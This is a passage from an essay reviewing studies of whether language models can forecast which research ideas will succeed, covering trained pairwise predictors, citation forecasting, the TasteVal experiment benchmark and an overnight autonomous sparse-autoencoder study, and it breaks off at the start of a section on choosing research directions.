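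These studies help assess the view that models show only hindsight, mainly by providing a human baseline. If a model picks winners among published ideas much more reliably than specialists could have beforehand, it is more likely to know some of the results than to have unusual judgment.

A decisive study would ask machine-learning researchers to record, before each experiment, which of two options they expect to win and how sure they are. It would also need rough estimates of how many results each researcher had seen and how closely each option resembled earlier work. If taste is condensed experience, accuracy should rise with the number of recent results a person has seen, and a formula fitted to someone's past forecasts and results should forecast new results about as well as that person does. If researchers were repeatedly accurate on unfamiliar options, even after accounting for what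 each had seen, that would suggest taste involves more than condensed experience.

Wen, Si and colleagues collected predictions from 25 specialists in language processing, too few to test whether accuracy rises with experience. With 25 people, the correlation between the two has to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and people's real accuracy typically varies by 4 percentage points around the average. With a hundred forecasts per person, measured accuracy would typically be off by about 5 points, which would lower the observed correlation to about 0.19. A study would need a little over 200 researchers to have a good chance of detecting it.

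A large AI company has that many researchers and already runs the experiments, so forecasting would add only about a minute of typing before each run. Researchers should forecast colleagues' experiments as well as their own, because people can make their own predictions come true by spending longer debugging the experiments they favour. This would measure how well people choose experiments, but not how well they choose research directions. A researcher might seriously commit to only five or six directions in a whole career, which is too few to judge that person's record, however many people take part.

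## Can models trained on past results pick winners among new ideas?

If research taste is compressed knowledge of which past ideas worked, training a language model on past results should make it better at predicting new ones. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Their system reads a research goal and descriptions of two ideas, such as two methods for tricking a chatbot into answering forbidden requests, and predicts which will score better. Several groups ran related tests in 2026 that defined success differently.

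### Building the pairs

Wen and colleagues collected papers from leading conferences in language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read the results tables and write a summary of each method without its results. Researchers often describe rival methods briefly and not very fairly, so the model summarized each older method from the paper that introduced it. They dropped the method if the model couldn't find that paper.

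They only paired ideas from the same paper, because different papers use different settings. The winner was the idea that did better on most of the benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. They left out ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

This gave 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. They trained GPT-4.1, which has a stated knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, and every test pair contains at least one idea published after that date. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers and earned a bonus for catching each other's mistakes. They found wrong labels in 11% of the pairs they sampled in the first round and 2.5% in the fourth.

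Before answering, the system can search for earlier papers. It writes a query, summarises the 15 closest papers from before June 2024, discards the irrelevant ones, and repeats until it has enough. Nobody had written about the new idea by then, so it looks for work on similar ideas or on the new idea's components. A date limit on search can still let in some hindsight, but the search helped much less than the training did. On 600 test pairs, GPT-4.1 without that training scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts, and 53.0% with summaries of whole papers.

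### What training changed

With the search, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% before training on the 6,000 outcomes and 77% afterwards. Other leading models of the time, including o3, did about as badly as GPT-4.1 before this training. During training, the model received the goal, the two ideas and the retrieved summaries, and learned to name the winner.

Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct predictions. This version scored only 48%. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound even when the answer was right, because the untrained model did hardly better than chance. So the successful version learned to pick winners without learning to explain its choices, like the nurses who detected infections before they could say how.

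The older GPT-3.5-turbo, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% after the same training. This counts against the simplest version of the outcome view, because both models were trained on the same outcomes but only GPT-4.1 learned much from them. The 6,000 labels contain at most 6,000 bits of information, about as much as 750 characters of plain text, so GPT-4.1 must have combined them with what it already knew. Wen and colleagues suspect that it benefited from better general reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research.

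GPT-4.1 might already know some of the answers, despite its stated cutoff. A model can remember results but not use them until it is trained to, so the untrained model's poor score doesn't rule out memory. Unpublished ideas would be a better check, and Wen and colleagues had a few.

### Thirty-three unpublished results

An earlier study of AI-generated research ideas had produced 35 projects on new ways of prompting language models. A language model proposed half of the ideas, and human specialists proposed the other half. Researchers then spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each project. None of the projects had appeared online, so GPT-4.1 could not have read the results. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each consisting of a new idea and the baseline it was supposed to beat.

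The system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The score should also be compared with simple rules, such as always picking the new idea or always picking the baseline. Either rule would have done equally well if its side had won 21 pairs.

Even so, this test is their best guide to everyday research, because the projects had not been through peer review and their authors had not already decided that the results were good enough to publish.

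### Forty-five pairs and 25 experts

For a human comparison, Wen and colleagues took 45 language-processing pairs on five topics and recruited five researchers for each topic. The researchers spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, and about two thirds of them had published on their topic.

| Who predicted | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The trained system | 29 | 64.4% |
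| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |

The system beat the majority by seven pairs, or 15.6 points. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, that gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could easily account for it. Detecting a real gap of this size reliably would take about 155 pairs. The system's own score is barely distinguishable from guessing, which would get 29 or more pairs right about 4% of the time.

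The best experts' score of 27 out of 45 is even harder to interpret, because Wen and colleagues chose the best person on each topic using results from the same test. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the top scorer would get about 6.2 right on average. Over five topics, that makes about 31 out of 45, more than either the best experts or the system got. The experts' answers were more alike than independent guesses would be, which makes a high score by luck less likely, but 27 is still weak evidence of how good the best experts are.

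The pairs were probably also hard. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and the system scored much lower on them than the 77% it got on the full test. The comparison suggests that experts find such predictions difficult, as DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters did, but it doesn't establish that the system is better than experts at choosing experiments.

### Counting inconsistent answers as wrong

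Language models sometimes pick an option because it comes first. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues tested each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted the pair as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Under this rule, a model with no skill scores 50% if it picks the same idea in both orders, 25% if it guesses independently each time, and 0% if it always picks the first idea.

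A model with some skill can therefore score near 50%. Untrained GPT-4.1 would score 52% if it gave consistent answers on 80% of the pairs and was right about 65% of those. Training might have improved its judgment, its consistency, or both. The 77% fairly measures how often the trained system names the winner regardless of order, but the 25-point gain probably doesn't come entirely from better judgment.

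### Whether the newer idea simply wins

Since each pair comes from a single paper, the newer idea probably wins most of the time, and a model could do well by recognising which idea it hasn't seen before. GPT-3.5-turbo's poor result doesn't rule this out, because its knowledge stopped in 2021 and ideas from 2023 and 2025 would have been equally unfamiliar to it.

Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut by splitting their test pairs into those where the newer idea won, those where the older idea won, and those where the ideas appeared within three months of each other. They report that the system's accuracy is not sensitive to which idea is newer. This is good evidence against the shortcut, because a system that always picked the newer idea would get every pair wrong where the older idea won.

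They also found that the system slightly favours longer descriptions. In another test, they added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and the system still performed well. But this test is weak because the system was trained on summaries of methods, which gave it little chance to learn that famous laboratories tend to win.

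Finally, they showed a language model small groups of pairs and asked it to suggest how the ideas the system liked differed from those it disliked. After dropping traits that were too common or too rare among the winners, they had 289 to test. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the winner had the trait more strongly than the loser, and 68.5% when it didn't. For 34 traits, accuracy in the second case was below 62%. Many of these traits amounted to being more complex or more specialised.

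Someone who holds the outcome view could reasonably call such preferences taste, because if specialised methods usually win, a researcher who has learned this from experience should favour them. But the pattern the system learned may hold only for published papers, since most specialised methods that failed were never published. A laboratory deciding what to try next has to choose among ideas that publication has not already filtered.

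### Small models and leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, by Srujan Mule, Aniketh Garikaparthi and Manasi Patwardhan, shows more clearly how much newness matters. The researchers took pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their benchmark scores. The winner in each pair was the idea that scored higher on the same benchmark. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, so the test has no near-ties.

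They trained small models with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 10,619 pairs and tested them on 869. Qwen3-8B scored 20% before training, and its best trained version scored 77%. GPT-5 scored 61% without this training. Mule and colleagues used the same strict rule about order, which explains how the untrained Qwen3-8B could score so far below 50%.

For the 77% result, Mule and colleagues divided the ideas between training and test sets within each publication period, so the model trained on results from the same years as the ones it had to predict. Qwen3's developers have not published its knowledge cutoff, and its training data may include many of the papers. Mule and colleagues removed results from the descriptions and argue that the model could hardly have memorised so many comparisons. But indirect leakage would be enough to raise its accuracy, for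 example if its training data included later papers that kept using one of the two methods.

In the test, the newer idea won 72% of the pairs whose ideas came from different years. Always choosing the newer idea, and guessing at random when both came from the same year, would score about 67%. The trained model beat that score, and it got 70% right even when the older idea won. But its accuracy was 85% when the newer idea won and only 65% when both ideas came from the same year. The 65% figure, from about 200 pairs, is probably the best estimate of its skill without help from dates.

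One version that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its choices sometimes wrote that it had picked an idea because the idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Another version stopped giving reasons and remained nearly as accurate.

Mule and colleagues also tried their models on pairs further from the training data:

| Test | Pairs | Model that only names the winner | Best trained version | GPT-5, untrained |
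|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing leaderboards, same years as training | 869 | 77% | 77% | 61% |
| Leaderboards in other fields, 2024 and later | 705 | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| The 2025 part of those | 52 | 54% | 58% | 48% |
| Pairs built by Wen and colleagues | 1,750 | 63% | 67% | not tested |

In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the training gave no clear advantage over GPT-5. Here too, inconsistent answers may make the scores understate the models' skill. If a model answered 85% of the pairs consistently, a score of 49% means it got about 58% of those right. On the 2025 pairs, the best version got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, a difference too small to mean much.

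The clearest date split in this work uses Llama 3.1, which has a December 2023 cutoff. After training, it scored 56% on the language-processing test and 31% on the later pairs from other fields. Those pairs differ in both date and subject, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from each.

The 67% on the pairs from Wen and colleagues is the most encouraging of these results because the two groups built their data independently and no idea in that test appeared in the training pairs. Mule and colleagues compare it with 51% for GPT-4.1 without training. Trained GPT-4.1 scored 77%, so a large part of the ability, but not all of it, carried over from one dataset to the other.

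### Predicting citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used far more data and defined winning differently. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, left out pairs with similar citation counts, and treated the more cited paper as the winner. The training set had 720,341 pairs from papers published up to 2024, in computer science, mathematics, physics and several smaller fields. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and received a reward if it named the more cited paper.

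This is easier to do at scale than comparing experimental results, but it tests whether a model can predict how much attention a finished piece of work will get from other researchers. The model doesn't have to predict how well the method worked, because the abstract usually includes that. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and can miss papers whose influence comes late.

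Their scores hardly fall on newer papers. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 pairs from the same period as the training data, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025. The model came out at the end of July 2025, so it could have read some of those papers. Tong and colleagues therefore also report its accuracy on 194 pairs published between September and December, whose outcomes it can't have remembered. There it rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

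Some indirect hindsight is still possible. The prompt told the model that the date was 10 December 2025, which suggests that the citation counts in the training data ran up to about then. Many citations of 2024 papers come from papers written in 2025, so a model trained on these counts would learn which subjects were popular in 2025, and so which of that autumn's papers were likely to do well. Somebody predicting in January 2025 would not have known this. A cleaner test would train only on citations made before the first test paper appeared.

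Recent knowledge also seems to matter. Qwen2.5, an older family of models released in September 2024, received the same training. Its 32-billion-parameter version scored 81.5% on the older papers, almost as well as the newer model, but only 73.9% on the papers from 2025. Tong and colleagues built the two test sets differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop fits Sourbut's idea that taste depreciates, and Zhang and Stadie's warning that a falling score need not mean a loss of memorised answers.

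Famous authors get more citations whatever they write, so Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same faculty member. They built another 245 pairs of papers on closely matched topics. Training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 points in both tests, which suggests that they learned more than to favor famous names and fashionable topics.

The training helped less in unfamiliar fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model only on computer science, its physics score rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on every field in the training data. Biology was not among those fields, and the fully trained model's score on 160 pairs of biology papers rose from 65.0% to 70.6%, a gain of nine pairs.

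Tong and colleagues then used one of their citation-trained judges to teach another model to propose ideas. Three large language models preferred its proposals to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. But proposals from a model taught by a judge without citation training also won 73% of the time, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning from citations. Nobody carried out any of the proposals, and the evaluators may share the judges' preferences.

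### Testing models without training them

In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether existing models can already make such predictions from earlier evidence. They gave each model a fixed collection of papers from 2021 to 2024, cut off its internet access, and asked about papers from 2025. One task was to pick the most cited of four papers from the same conference. Another was to predict whether a paper would receive an ordinary acceptance, a lesser one, or one of two kinds of award.

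Ye and colleagues also asked about awards for older papers, to check whether models remembered the winners. Models that did should have scored higher on the older papers. Of 11 models, seven did better on the newer papers, three did worse, and one scored zero on both. GPT-5.2 scored 3.5% on the older papers and 28.7% on the newer ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 47.2% and 29.5%. Guessing evenly among the four answers would give 25%. The highest score on the newer papers was 33.6%, which the best of 11 models would reach by luck fairly often.

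We can learn little about hindsight from these changes. A score of 3.5% on a question with four answers is much worse than guessing, so something other than poor judgment must be involved. The runs often failed for practical reasons, such as repeating searches until they ran out of steps. Ye and colleagues warn that the older and newer papers also differ in difficulty, and in an accompanying article they describe the benchmark as late-stage work in progress.

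On the citation task, letting models explore the evidence with software tools improved accuracy by about 10 points on average. This is a small sign that a record of past outcomes helps even when a model only reads it while answering. In the social sciences, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that leading models perform close to chance even when prompted with evaluation criteria, and proposes training them on which journals published what. Having read a great deal of research doesn't seem to be enough for a model to make these judgments well.

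### How far the training reaches

The four main tests differ so much that their scores can't be ranked, but the comparison shows where each is strong.

| Test | What counts as winning | Protection against hindsight | Score on older ideas | Score on newer ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Better on most benchmarks in one paper | At least one idea from after the stated cutoff | No such test | 52% before training, 77% after |
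| Mule and colleagues | Higher score on one leaderboard | Results removed; a few pairs from 2025 | 20% before, 77% after | 4% before, 54% after |
| Tong and colleagues | More citations | Papers from after the model's release | 70% before, 83% after | 70% before, 81% after |
| Ye and colleagues | Correct acceptance or award level | Fixed evidence, no internet | 0% to 47%, untrained | 0% to 34%, untrained |

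Wen and colleagues' result is the best evidence that a model can learn usable judgment about experiments from a record of past outcomes. It covers new methods in familiar fields, published within about a year of the cutoff and compared on existing benchmarks. Training on past outcomes helps a good deal with such ideas. Accuracy in practice is probably nearer 65% than 77%, since scores are roughly 65% on unpublished projects and on leaderboard pairs from the same year. That would still be useful to a team that can test only one of two ideas.

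Both Mule's and Tong's results suggest that the advantage shrinks in fields the training didn't cover, as the outcome view predicts. Nobody has yet measured how quickly it shrinks with time. That would require keeping one trained system unchanged and testing it on new papers every few months. A steady fall in accuracy would suggest that its knowledge of which ideas work was going out of date.

A test on a laboratory's own experiments, including the ones it abandoned, would be the most likely to overturn this conclusion. The system would have to record its predictions before each run, and the laboratory would compare them with simple rules such as always backing the established method. With about 100 pairs, a system that is right 64% of the time would have a good chance of showing that it beats guessing. If the system did no better than the simple rules, most of its 77% accuracy would reflect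 what researchers choose to publish. If its accuracy instead stayed near 77%, even on methods unlike anything in its training pairs, it would be much harder to argue that it relies on patterns from similar past results.

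## Can models choose experiments well when no answer is published?

The models that learned to pick winners from past results had to choose between two ideas that other people had already proposed and tried. A working researcher also has to come up with experiments, interpret the results, and finish before the computing budget runs out. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to test these skills on eight unreleased problems that they wrote themselves. No model can have read the answers, but the models know a lot about methods that might lead to them, so their scores are hard to interpret.

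### How the test works

Each task is a fixed research problem with a numerical score. The problems range from choosing training text for a language model to making a model resist prompts designed to trick it. The model under test, which Jaffe and Sherburn call the Researcher, describes an experiment in words and never writes code. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher reads the report and proposes the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model is directing it.

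The Researcher has one graphics processor, runs one experiment at a time, and can use 40 hours of processor time within 120 hours of real time. Time it spends thinking while the processor is idle doesn't count towards the 40 hours.

For this to test the Researcher's judgment, the Coder must not add ideas of its own. Another model therefore rejects any experiment description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. A similar check catches reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next. The Coder scores each submission on a validation set and a hidden test set. The Researcher sees only the validation score, and the test score decides the result.

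Jaffe and Sherburn describe one task that they left out of the test. The Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (fragments of text) from uncleaned web pages in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average loss on cleaner text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. In their example, the Researcher starts by giving each language an equal share of about 55 million tokens, so the model reads all the Zulu between four and five times. The Researcher might then test whether so much repetition helps, or whether to remove menus and cookie notices, and each test uses up some of the 40 hours.

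For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant research before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budget as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

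The reference for each task is the best of about three expert attempts, while a model's result is the average of six runs. This makes the comparison harder on the models than one with an average expert would be.

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert uses the full 40-hour budget to reach a final score and the model reaches the same score in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 40/20, or 2. When the model does worse than the expert, they compare the two at the model's final score instead. They estimate that the expert needed only 2.8 hours to match what OpenAI's o1 achieved in 40, which gives o1 a multiplier of 0.07.

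Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1. Some models are so far from the expert that a direct comparison is not very informative, so they compare early models with GPT-4 and the newest ones with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units.

They also score the quality of the final result, regardless of how long it took, with 0 for a deliberately weak starting solution and 1 for the expert's result.

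| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

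Among the models in the standard setup, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. It refused one task, but its multiplier is almost the same, 2.25, when all models are scored on only the other seven. The intervals are wide mostly because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn say they trust the trend more than any single model's number.

### Why the two measures disagree

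The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7–5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn use this rate to forecast AI progress. But final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

Most of the difference comes from how scores rise during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 0.9 after 10 hours and needs another 30 hours to get to 1.0. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 0.25, and one that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The second model's final score is only 11% higher, but its multiplier is four times as large. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, while the final score rose 13%.

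The three-month doubling describes how much sooner models reach roughly the result an expert would. That matters to a laboratory paying for the computing, but it is much weaker evidence of whether models can find something an expert would have missed.

Newer models keep making progress for longer. After 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved their test score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often spent the rest of the budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

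### When nobody reveals the scoring rule

Frontier research rarely comes with a reliable score, so Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that its submissions would be scored on hidden data, but not how, and gave it no validation set. On these versions, the compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5.

Withholding the rule roughly halved the multiplier for both models, but with only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The share of Opus 5.0's multiplier that remained could be anywhere from 19% to 104%. If other tasks vary as much as these four, reliably detecting a real halving would take about twelve tasks. The experts never attempted the messy versions, so the multipliers on those versions compare the models with people who could see their scores.

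In almost every messy run, the models made their own scoring sets. Opus 5.0 often picked public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for a missing score is a research skill, but it also benefits from knowing which public datasets exist and what they contain, so a model that has read widely has an advantage.

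### No inventions, from models or people

Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, by how original they were. A *tuned* submission follows an existing recipe and adjusts its settings. A *composed* one combines published parts that nobody had put together before, and a *modified* one changes the structure of at least one part. An *invented* submission contains a structural part that isn't in the literature.

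None of the 540 submissions was invented. Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including experiments that failed, and found no inventions there either. Most submissions were tuned in runs with multipliers below 0.5 and composed in runs above that. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol produced more than one modified submission in its 30.

The experts did much the same. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, and none were inventions. If one in ten expert attempts were an invention, a group of 24 would still produce none about 8% of the time, so the sample is too small to show that experts never invent. But the results don't suggest that the experts did better than the models by being more inventive. Forty hours on one processor may be too little to make invention worth the risk.

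The labels also depend on the labeller, Claude Fable 5.0, which searched the literature for each submission. It might have labelled a published part new because it missed an obscure paper, or a new part published because it accepted a loose match. A "composed" design can still be nontrivial. A strict labeller might call even the Transformer modified rather than invented, since attention was already in use before it.

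Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress so far has come from shallow and moderate optimisation, meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of existing methods. They warn that progress may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### What "uncontaminated" can mean

Jaffe and Sherburn call their tasks uncontaminated because there is no solution to copy. The parts of a solution are published, so both models and experts could read about them, and the newer models could search the web during the run. Requiring unpublished parts would have excluded nearly everything the experts did as well.

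Whether a model has hindsight here therefore depends on how narrowly one defines the idea being judged. Many people have published results from filtering web pages, but nobody has published results for the particular pool of pages in the nine-language task. The task's instructions also reveal that the scored text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection of filtered web text. A model that had read how FineWeb-2's pages were chosen could imitate those filters without any information about this task's result.

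Knowing which past ideas worked can produce a large compute multiplier. Suppose ten published techniques might help with a task, each takes the same time to test, and only one makes a big difference. A researcher who tries them in random order finds it after 5.5 tests on average. A researcher who knows from past results that it must be one of three finds it after two. The second researcher has a multiplier of 2.75 without any new insight into the task. A person who reads for 16 hours beforehand probably can't narrow the list as well as a model that has read most of the field.

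On the outcome view, this is what taste is, and it is foresight because nobody knew which technique would work on this task. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that models have more than hindsight, at least when they select experiments. But it doesn't establish whether the best models have anything beyond a condensed record of which past ideas worked, because such a record could explain all of Opus 5.5's lead over the experts.

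One finding suggests that the size of a model's record isn't all that matters. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 with three amounts of reasoning, and its multiplier rose from 0.58 at the lowest setting to 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Its training was identical each time, so it had the same record to draw on. In another version, the model had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the running experiment finished first. Its multiplier was then 1.38 times that of the highest ordinary setting, though the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18. In this version, the model often wrote down predictions before seeing the results and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely, so the gain may have come from reading as well as thinking.

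### Predicting a score and recognising noise

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how well models predict experimental results, the skill that Greenblatt suggested training. They used 1,173 experiments that models and experts had run on four of the tasks. Each model read the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, then predicted the experiment's score. The results existed only in Jaffe and Sherburn's records, so this too tested foresight.

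Jaffe and Sherburn divided each miss by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If scores had been moving by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that was wrong by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5. Always predicting the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Even a perfect predictor couldn't reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time. They ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that the error can't fall below about 0.211.

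The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and this limit. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if that continues, models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The compute multiplier has grown faster, rising about eightfold from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5. Small gains in prediction may save a lot of computing, but the multiplier's recent jump could also come from something else, such as better opening choices. The test doesn't separate what a model knew beforehand from what it learned by reading the run's earlier scores. Hiding those scores would show how much they contribute.

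In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts were better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. If a researcher tries 20 changes that have no effect, the best one will look, on average, about 1.9 standard deviations better than it is, and keeping it means basing the next experiment on a chance result.

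Models have surely read the advice to repeat experiments, since it appears in many guides, but reading it isn't enough to make them follow it. The experts' practical experience seems to help here. Failing to repeat experiments probably doesn't lower TasteVal scores much, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, low-noise scoring. It would matter more in a laboratory where measurements are noisier.

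### An algorithm from 2010

In a smaller case, a model made a good choice from published ideas, but it was hard to tell how valuable the choice was. A sparse autoencoder helps researchers study a neural network by trying to break its internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* used an artificial model with about 16,000 known features. Claude Opus 4.6 ran overnight with instructions to improve the autoencoder's score.

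The score, F1, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how accurately the tool detects when each feature is active. The best design the researcher had tested scored 0.88, and a simple classifier scored 0.97. Claude reached 0.95 by morning and 0.97 within another day, with occasional help. Each attempt took only about 20 minutes to train.

One of the five changes behind this improvement was the researcher's own idea. Two were already options in the researcher's code, and the researcher had hinted at one of them. Claude brought in the other two from published papers without prompting. The change that impressed the researcher most was based on LISTA, a 2010 method for finding which of many possible components make up a signal.

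An ordinary sparse autoencoder estimates the active features in one step. Claude's version then rebuilds the signal from that estimate and uses the difference from the original signal to correct the estimate. Suppose feature A is active at strength 1, and feature B is inactive but resembles A closely enough that the first estimate gives it a strength of 0.6. The rebuilt signal then contains too much of B. Claude's version weights the correction at 0.3, which lowers A to 0.89 and B to 0.42, a proportionally larger drop for B.

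The researcher had never heard of LISTA, but thought trying it would be obvious to somebody who knew both fields. A commenter went further, saying that people working on sparse autoencoders already knew algorithms of this kind in 2024. Claude adapted LISTA to learn the features and the method for detecting them at the same time, which the 2010 work didn't do, so Jaffe and Sherburn's labeller might well call Claude's version modified.

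The success depended on knowing about a method that had worked on a related problem, as the outcome view would predict. It also shows the advantage of a broad record over a deep one in a single field. But the researcher reports that many of Claude's ideas failed and doesn't say how many. Without that number, we can't judge how good Claude was at picking ideas, only that it found one that worked while trying many with little effort.

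It also isn't yet clear that the idea is useful. On real language models, the new method seems to break at a weight of 0.3, and at lower weights the researcher couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000. Commenters worried that automated research like this often selects changes that only look better by chance, because a model can try far more variants than a person can. The researcher agreed that this probably happened a lot in the study, but thought the approach would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of its output were insightful.

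Claude had two other weaknesses that also appear in studies of chess players. It tended to keep building on the first thing that worked, and needed nudging to try something completely different. It could also be too confident about what a result meant. Once, a bug kept an experiment from testing the intended idea, and Claude declared that the idea didn't work. It found the mistake only after the researcher told it to check whether the code was running.

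### Taste or optimisation?

The machine-learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected to calling what TasteVal measures "taste". Any such dispute is partly about what the word means, since TasteVal leaves out the choice of problems, which is what Olah means by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn call what they measure *experimental* taste.

This broader use has precedent. *TastyBench* had already used the term "tactical taste" for designing experiments and analysing results, which it compared to choosing how to climb a mountain. It also described taste as multiplying the value of computing. *Research is exploration* defines taste as the rules of thumb that help a researcher generate, refine and select plans for experiments. By these definitions, TasteVal measures a central part of taste.

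The more substantial question is whether TasteVal measures judgment or just efficient optimisation. An ordinary tuning program also uses past results to choose its next trial, and few people would say it has taste. TasteVal seems to require more than tuning, since runs that relied mostly on tuning usually had multipliers below 0.5, and models that spent their budget adjusting one early solution did badly. But each task has a clear score and quick feedback, the conditions in which trial and error works best.

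Skill at tasks with a clear score may not carry over to decisions without one. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The closely related Fable 5.1, however, has a multiplier above 1 on TasteVal. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the people's preferences in *TASTE* could be wrong, but the contrast is a reason for caution. Zhong and colleagues find that models fall further short in turning a community's research directions into concrete approaches than in finding those directions, though the study measures agreement with published papers, not whether an approach works.

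Two additions to TasteVal would do much to settle the question. Jaffe and Sherburn could give an ordinary tuning program the same 40 hours, starting from a standard published recipe. If its multiplier were near 1, the models' scores would mostly reflect optimisation. If it stayed well below 0.5, the gap would measure what the models' choices add. They could also have experts attempt the messy tasks, where a researcher has to decide what counts as progress. A model that kept its lead over people there would show judgment that can't be imitated by a tuning program, which needs a score.

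Testing whether taste is more than a condensed record of what has worked would require pairs of similar-looking tasks. The usual methods would work on one task in each pair and fail on the other because of some feature described in the instructions. A researcher who understood why the methods work could predict the failure, while one who knew only that they usually work would have to run them to discover it. The measure would be how much of the 40 hours each researcher spent on the usual methods before giving them up. The experts would have to attempt both versions too, because they might rely on the usual methods just as heavily as the models do.

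## Can models choose which problems to pursue?

Jaffe and Sherburn left direction-setting out of TasteVal. To test direction-setting, evaluators must first decide what counts as a good direction. They have used the preferences of experienced people, what a field went on to study, citations, and how the work turned out. If choosing a direction only requires knowing what worked, a model that has read most of the literature should do well by all of these standards.

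### What experienced researchers prefer

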